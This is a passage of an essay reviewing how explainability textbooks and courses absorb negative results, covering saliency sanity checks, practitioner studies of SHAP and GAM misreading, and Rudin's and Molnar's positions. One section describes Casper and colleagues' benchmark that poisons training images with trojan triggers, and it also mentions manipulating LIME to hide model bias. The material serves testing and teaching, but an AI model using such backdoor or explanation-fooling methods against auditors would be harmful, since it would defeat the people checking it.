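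One correction did reach teaching material. In November 2020 Adebayo and colleagues replaced their guided backpropagation experiments because of a bug, and added that the conclusions were the same. Mucsányi and colleagues warn readers that earlier versions of the paper show quite different and even more extreme results. Their warning appeared at most 35 months after the correction. It probably helped that the correction was in the paper itself, where anyone who looked up the current version would see it, whereas an author has to search for replies by other researchers.

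### Do researchers write more up-to-date textbooks?

The table isn't a good test of this, since people who work on interpretability or closely related problems wrote all three main texts. Thampi, who writes for practitioners, included the sanity checks as well. The texts differ in the kind of research their authors follow.

Mucsányi and colleagues cover results about images quickly. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (April 2022), Jain and colleagues showed that blanking out parts of a picture can add information instead of removing it, which undermines occlusion tests. After they removed patches from a photograph of a flatworm, a standard network classified it as a crossword puzzle. The Tübingen book included a subsection on the problem 18 months after the preprint.

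It also gives several pages to *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 22 months after the paper appeared. Colin and colleagues showed people images with the model's predictions and saliency maps, then asked them to predict what the model would do with new images. The maps helped people notice when a classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background. On a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, no method helped people predict better than they did without explanations.

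These negative results were taught at length in under two years. The book also teaches LIME and SHAP, but its bibliography omits "Fooling LIME and SHAP", which used tabular data and was 47 months old by then. Lecturers at LMU Munich do the reverse, teaching the manipulation but not saliency maps.

So authors may pick up results quickly in the area they work in and miss equally important ones in neighbouring areas. This fits the table better than the idea that active researchers are quicker in general. It also suggests that having someone from a neighbouring area read the draft would be an easy remedy.

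### Tests, theorems and software

Results that students can reproduce themselves are well suited to teaching. One undated course handout, also called *Saliency Maps*, presents the sanity checks as part of the approach from the start. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for new master's and PhD students in medical image computing, has them randomise models, layers and labels. It also covers shortcut learning, where a network relies on an artefact instead of the disease, using images with deliberately planted artefacts.

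The impossibility theorem appears in only one bibliography in the table, but it is more than four years younger than the sanity checks, so this doesn't show that theorems are slow to reach teaching material. Molnar's third edition cites the theorem 27 months after its preprint, and no dated text in the table cites the sanity checks that soon after theirs. The theorem may therefore be spreading no more slowly than the sanity checks did at the same age.

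An experiment that students can run themselves may not reach the textbooks either. Anyone who can train a classifier can repeat Slack and colleagues' experiment, but two of the three main texts leave it out. It is a less convenient exercise than a sanity check, though, because students must first build a model designed to fool LIME, whereas they can run a sanity check on whatever network is already loaded.

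Software might matter more than any of this. If the documentation of a popular package warned about a result, authors who use the package to make their examples would be unlikely to miss it. Testing this properly would require dated copies of the documentation, which the table doesn't include. The best single example is Molnar's passage on unrealistic inputs, which he rewrote after the SHAP package changed its default.

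Software also seems to spread methods faster than doubts about them. Bau sends students to a notebook that uses Captum, Facebook's library of attribution methods, to try several of them on images. The suggested exercise produces maps but doesn't include scrambling the network, although the notes have just explained why one should. Molnar ran a guest post on Shapley interactions in his newsletter in December 2024, and three months later his third edition recommended shapiq, a 2024 package that computes them. Under the table's rules, that lag is at most 15 months, shorter than any closed lag for the four negative results.

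### Medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have measured this kind of delay with far better data. In *A Comparison of Results of Meta-analyses of Randomized Control Trials and Recommendations of Clinical Experts*, Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) studied heart attack treatments. They pooled each treatment's trials again whenever a new trial appeared, which let them date when the evidence became convincing. They then compared that date with the advice in successive editions of medical textbooks and in review articles.

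By the early 1970s, pooled trials showed fewer deaths with clot-dissolving drugs, but most experts didn't recommend the drugs until more than ten years later. Experts were also slow to act on negative evidence. Many kept recommending lidocaine as a precaution even though trials never showed that this saved lives.

The ten-year lag isn't directly comparable with the lags of 28 and 41 months because they measure different intervals. Antman and colleagues counted from when many trials together had settled the question, which is later than the first paper, to when experts changed their advice. A mention among the drawbacks wouldn't have counted. By that standard, Molnar's lag would be more than 64 months instead of 28, and it would not have ended, because his verdict on LIME stayed the same in both later editions.

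Psychology offers a closer parallel, since its textbooks also have to handle criticism of famous work. Ferguson, Brown and Torres (2018), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, checked 24 leading introductory textbooks. Many presented disputed research without mentioning the dispute, or repeated legends as fact. One legend is that 38 neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without helping. Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins showed in 2007 that the evidence doesn't support this story, so textbook authors had about a decade to correct it.

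Ferguson and colleagues examined each book at only one point in time. Like the table above, their data therefore show an unfinished lag for books that still repeat the legend and give no exact dates for books that don't. A better study in either field would follow the same books through every edition.

The amount of rewriting required may explain part of the difference between the fields. Textbooks often use the Genovese story to introduce the whole topic of why bystanders fail to help, so an author who drops it needs a new opening for the chapter. Molnar could add his two sentences on fooling LIME without changing anything else. If explainability authors look quick, it may be because they have mostly made the easiest kind of change.

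## Should negative results be caveats or the central lesson?

Rebuilding a chapter around a negative result takes much more work than adding two sentences to its list of limitations, and it leaves less room for the method. The extra work is worthwhile only if readers misuse the method after a short warning and would use it better after a longer discussion of the result. Researchers have fairly good evidence that people misuse explanation tools, but almost none on whether teaching prevents it.

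### How practitioners read explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists what commonly goes wrong in their work. They then built six such problems into a task and watched 11 practitioners at a large technology company attempt it. The data came from the 1994 American census, and the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, the researchers had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, so the predictions spiked at that age.

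Five of the 11 participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so people can read the model directly from the curves. Everyone got a printed tutorial. On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed something odd about age, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and concluded, "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

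The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as everyone else. Across all groups, roughly two thirds thought it was ready. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in the explanation of a single prediction, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all.

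The negative results don't describe these mistakes. The model did predict high incomes at 38, and both tools showed this correctly. Someone who knew about sanity checks and impossibility theorems would still have had to ask why 38-year-olds had such high incomes. But any textbook on SHAP should teach what a score means, and most participants didn't know this even with a tutorial available.

The 2020 study had no comparison group working without these tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They gave 119 practitioners the same kind of census data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

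| Group | People | Average time in minutes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 19.7 | 59.2% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42.4% |
| Interactive dashboard for a GAM | 22 | 3.3 | 40.9% |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 23 | 4.6 | 41.7% |

All four groups with explanation tools did worse than the group without them. (The abstract says that people with tools were "17% less accurate", but that is the percentage-point gap between the group without tools and the group with SHAP charts. The relative drop is 28%.) *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a similar result from 2021, in which LIME and SHAP led to lower accuracy than the raw data alone.

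The first group in the table had some access to explanations. Their notebook included code for measuring feature importance and a link to software for explaining single predictions, which they had to get working themselves. They could also ask for hints. So the experiment compares charts people receive with charts they have to produce, and doesn't show that explanations are harmful in themselves. The researchers suspect that reading documentation and writing code kept people engaged enough to look carefully at the results.

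Experience with machine learning didn't make people less likely to settle for a plausible answer. People who understood their tool's capabilities better were less likely to pick the wrong answer that looked right on the chart, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). This suggests that knowledge alone may do little to change behaviour, though the researchers measured knowledge of the tools' capabilities, not of their published failures.

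### What students learn from a course

The practitioners had a printed tutorial rather than a course, so we can't infer from their mistakes what a semester of teaching would achieve. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues (2025) describe a University of Edinburgh course with nine lectures and four practical tutorials, which they evaluated with 16 master's students. They cite the 2020 study of practitioners as a reason for teaching the course.

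The course teaches the skill those practitioners lacked. In the SHAP workbook, students answer questions about what the horizontal axis of a chart means, what a value of −1.5 means, and whether SHAP values can express probabilities. The SHAP lecture ends with open questions, including how a biased model could "trick" SHAP and how to remedy KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent. Students therefore learn about the manipulation and the flaw behind it together, which is unusual. The course leaves more general limitations until the last lecture, on future research.

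Every student passed, though *Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier preprint on the same course, reports that students could run the SHAP code but did worse at comparing feature importance or interpreting the graphs. In the 2025 article, evaluating explanations is still the hardest part for students. Most of the positive results come from students' ratings of their own abilities, and no second class was taught the limitations in a different way for comparison. We can conclude that reading SHAP output is hard even for students who practise it, but not that teaching the limitations differently would work better.

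A course can at least bring in new evidence quickly, because adding a paper to a reading list takes far less work than revising a chapter. Venkatagiri (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, summarised the 2020 study for a class on 26 February, two months before it appeared in conference proceedings.

### Molnar's case for imperfect methods

In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar mostly agrees with the critics but sees their objections as guidance for research. He recalls a fellow statistician who kept adding requirements to every analysis they proposed to clients, until he was only listing limitations that nobody could solve. Stating limitations is good, Molnar writes, but at some point someone has to make a decision. A company that needs to understand its model this month can't wait for a perfect definition of feature importance.

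Molnar also reports that when he used several methods on one model, they usually gave a coherent picture of it. Partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature, are unreliable in theory when features are correlated. In practice, his mostly looked much like the plots from a method designed for correlated features. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal. Coherence is also weaker support than it seems, since methods that share an assumption can give the same wrong answer.

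Molnar accepts that nobody should use a method that does more harm than good, a condition his critics could also accept. He considers the balance of harm and good nearly impossible to measure, because that would take a representative sample of real uses and a way to measure success. The 2024 experiment measured it for one artificial task, and the ready-made charts made people less accurate. One task isn't a representative sample, but the result means that defenders can't assume an imperfect explanation is better than none.

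The balance may differ between groups of users. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper otherwise very critical of the field, says explanation methods have largely benefited developers who debug models. This supports Molnar's view for the readers he mainly writes for, although the participants in the 2024 experiment were also practitioners.

If Molnar is right, negative results belong in caveats, as long as the caveats help readers decide when to avoid a method. His LIME chapter had such a caveat, advising against using LIME for debugging or where the law may require a full explanation, but he removed it in 2025.

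### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem in high-stakes settings, such as a bank or hospital, by using a model that people can read instead of explaining a black box. Her 2019 argument, as Kaur and colleagues summarise it, is that post-hoc explanations may not faithfully represent what the model does. An auditor can inspect a readable model directly, so a developer can't hide a bias by fooling LIME.

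How convincing this is depends on how much accuracy one loses. In the 2020 study, the GAM lost none. It was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the boosted trees that SHAP explained. The survey participants also read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less mental effort.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Munich student book, Renkl retells a study in which models learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that therefore treated them as low-risk would put them in danger. With a generalized additive model (GAM), a doctor can see how asthma affects the model's prediction and correct it before anyone uses the model.

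Renkl nevertheless rejects using only simple models, because this excludes better-performing ones before anyone has compared them. This objection is strong for images, speech and text, where the traditional statistical models don't work, but much weaker for tables like the census data, where the two kinds of model did equally well.

People also misread models that are easy to read, which is a more awkward problem for Rudin. In the 2024 experiment, the group with GAM charts did hardly better than the group with SHAP charts, even though a GAM's charts are the model and so can't misrepresent it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study of 200 online participants that used only logistic regression and decision trees. Feature importance was among the easiest explanations to understand, but people were also especially likely to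 draw conclusions from it that it didn't support. Those who did so tended to be overconfident.

None of this refutes Rudin's argument, which is about faithfulness. An auditor who misreads a GAM can correct the mistake by looking again, but looking again at an unfaithful explanation doesn't help. Because people can misread interpretable models, a textbook organised around her advice, with those models first and post-hoc methods as a last resort, would still have to teach them how to read charts.

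### Choosing the task before the method

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know before choosing an attribution method. They prove that a method that satisfies completeness can answer one question correctly but do no better than guessing on another.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* supports this by tracing the same three stages through research on images, text and graphs. First, researchers propose a method and demonstrate it in a simple setting. Then others find that it fails in some way. Finally, further tests contradict each other, and practitioners still can't tell which version to use for which task.

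For text, the main example is attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each word. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could produce nearly the same output, and concluded that attention isn't an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within the year that the experiments were too weak to support this. They also dropped data sets on which attention hadn't improved the model, since there was no reason to expect an explanation from a part the model didn't need. Others then found that whether attention explains the output depends on the type of language task.

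Whether an attribution method has failed can also depend on the task. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* criticises attribution methods for highlighting suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the outcome but help the model predict it. Suppose one hospital sensor records a patient's signal plus background noise, x₁ = s + n, and a second records only the noise, x₂ = n. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal. If s = 1 and n = 2, the prediction is 1, and the Shapley values against a baseline of zeros are 3 and −2. A doctor looking for signs of disease should ignore the second value, because background noise carries no information about the patient, but an engineer deciding which sensors to maintain needs it, because the model doesn't work without the second sensor.

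Practitioners also notice the lack of a clear question. One participant in the 2020 study said, "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me".

But people often use explanations to look for faults they haven't thought of. Someone who hasn't thought to ask whether a model treats 38-year-olds strangely will have difficulty choosing the best method to detect it. Task-first advice works well for the loan applicant and the auditor, who have specific questions, but less well for a programmer exploring a new model.

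### Casper's test with planted faults

Researchers can turn this open-ended search into a task with a known answer by planting the fault themselves. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) gave an image classifier 12 trojans, which are deliberately trained links between a trigger and a wrong output. They tested attribution methods on the four trojans whose trigger was a small picture pasted into the image.

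The researchers pasted each trigger into about one in 3,000 training images, changed the labels of those images, and trained the network for two more passes through the data. Afterwards, the network classified images with a smiley face as bullfrogs 95.8% of the time and images with a clownfish as albatrosses 93.3% of the time. A green star made it classify wallets as orangutans, and a strawberry made it classify red wolves as geese. Its accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

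A good attribution should highlight the trigger, which is a picture pasted into the image. Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on 100 images containing triggers, using the networks ResNet50 and VGG19. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and compared the results with an edge detector's.

Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average: the plain gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling. Integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and guided Grad-CAM did not.

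The scoring can give a low mark to a map that a programmer would find useful. The trigger measured 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. A map that marked only a 16 × 16 square inside it would show where the fault is, but its correlation with the mask would be just 0.24. But networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults are probably harder to find. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is unclear how far failure on their test shows that a tool has no value.

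Casper and colleagues also argue, independently of the scores, that an attribution can show a trigger only if the user already has an image that contains it. Someone with a folder of smiley-face pictures that the network classifies as bullfrogs can find the problem without an attribution map. They therefore prefer feature synthesis, which generates images that provoke a particular output and needs no examples of the fault. They tested nine such methods by asking 100 people per method to pick the right trigger from eight options. None of the methods led people to the right answer more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Attributions were measured differently, so the two sets of results can't show which approach is better.

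Attribution methods have had some success at finding faults in models. Casper and colleagues mention earlier work that used them to guide searches for text that fools language models, although these searches stayed close to an existing example.

These results date from 2023 and cover only two older image networks, so the design of the test remains more useful than the ranking of methods. Casper and colleagues launched a competition based on their benchmark. The medical imaging tutorial *When Explanations Lie* uses the same idea for teaching, by planting artefacts in images. A textbook that took this position would turn negative results into exercises in which readers plant a fault and check whether the method finds it.

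### The Munich book on limitations

LMU Munich's *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2020), the student book from the 2019 seminar, makes failure the central lesson. The preface lists four conditions under which the methods may not work well: the model contains interactions, features are strongly correlated, the model gets causal relationships wrong, or the user chooses the wrong settings. After the introduction, 13 chapters cover the methods in four groups.

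| Methods | Introduced in | Problems investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence plots | Chapter 2 | Correlated features; causal interpretation |
| Accumulated local effects | Chapter 5 | Comparison with partial dependence; choice of intervals, stepwise models and categories |
| Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out | Chapter 8 | Correlated features; partial and individual importance; training or test data |
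| LIME | Chapter 12 | Choice of neighbourhood; sampling and unstable weights |

Nine chapters investigate problems and four introduce methods, which reverses the usual proportions. Of these methods, only LIME scores the features behind a single prediction, while the others describe a model's behaviour across many cases.

None of the four groups of results has its own chapter. The sanity checks tested saliency maps, which the book doesn't cover, and the disagreement study and the impossibility theorems came out after it. The work on fooling LIME appeared between the seminar and the date on the preface, 5 October 2020, so the students could have added it only after finishing their projects. But a reader who has studied correlated features and LIME's sampling already knows most of why LIME can be fooled.

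The introduction is much less cautious than this structure suggests. Renkl writes that interpretation methods "ensure causal relationships, robustness, reliability and establish trust and fairness". No explanation method can ensure any of these, and the preface itself warns that the methods may fail when the model gets causal relationships wrong. So even a book devoted to limitations can open with claims that are too strong, and a student who reads only the first chapter would come away more confident in the methods than the people who wrote the later chapters.

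### What AI safety readers are sent to

The limits of attribution matter a great deal to AI safety researchers because they worry especially about failures that ordinary tests miss. *[Book] Interpretable Machine Learning*, a post for AI safety readers, recommends Molnar's book as an introduction to "traditional, non AI safety interpretability". It quotes starter resources that direct newcomers to the material on LIME, Shapley values, SHAP and saliency maps.

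The post refers to the second edition, as updated in October 2022. Molnar puts the sanity checks and the manipulation of LIME among the limitations, so newcomers who follow the post's advice will find them there. But the starter resources also recommend his post and paper on common pitfalls, so newcomers also have separate readings on limitations.

Readers who learn about saliency maps as background to other work may never compute one, so the negative results are arguably more important to them than the instructions for computing a map. If Casper and colleagues are right that attributions can't reveal failures missing from the available data, this limitation is the main thing these readers need to know about saliency maps.

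### Does placement change what readers do?

Nobody seems to have taught two groups the same method, with its limitations presented in different places, and then compared how the groups used it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close.

*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) found that, for managers using software that recommends job applicants, the value of an explanation depended on how much the managers knew about AI. It concludes that training in AI literacy needs testing as much as the explanations do. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) showed with 136 participants that imperfect explanations affect how much people rely on an AI system and how well they perform with it. This makes it more important to warn people about imperfect explanations, but it doesn't show whether a warning works.

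*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compares explanation charts alone with the same charts plus a description written by a language model. It measures how well 128 participants think they understand the charts and how much they trust them, which are poor substitutes for actual understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied people without technical training who used SHAP-based explanations, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online. The participants' belief that they understood the model weakened once the researchers examined it.

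That finding suggests a reason to teach tests rather than rely on caveats. A caveat works only if readers remember it when reading a chart, and a chart that looks clear gives them little reason to recall it. Xuan and colleagues propose stating an explanation's limitations explicitly, which would put the caveat where people need it, but they didn't test this. Readers might remember the limitations longer after an exercise in which their own interpretation turns out to be wrong. The 2024 experiment fits this idea, since the people who had to work for their explanations gave the best answers, but it didn't include teaching about limitations.

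Teachers could test this directly without much difficulty by randomly giving students one of three versions of a chapter on SHAP, with the limitations at the end, in exercises, or as the organising idea. Every student would then examine two models, one with a planted fault, such as the spike at age 38, and one without. The sound model matters because students who learn mostly about failures might reject every explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) counts misplaced distrust among the harms of bad explanations, and a chapter that taught students to dismiss good ones would do similar harm.
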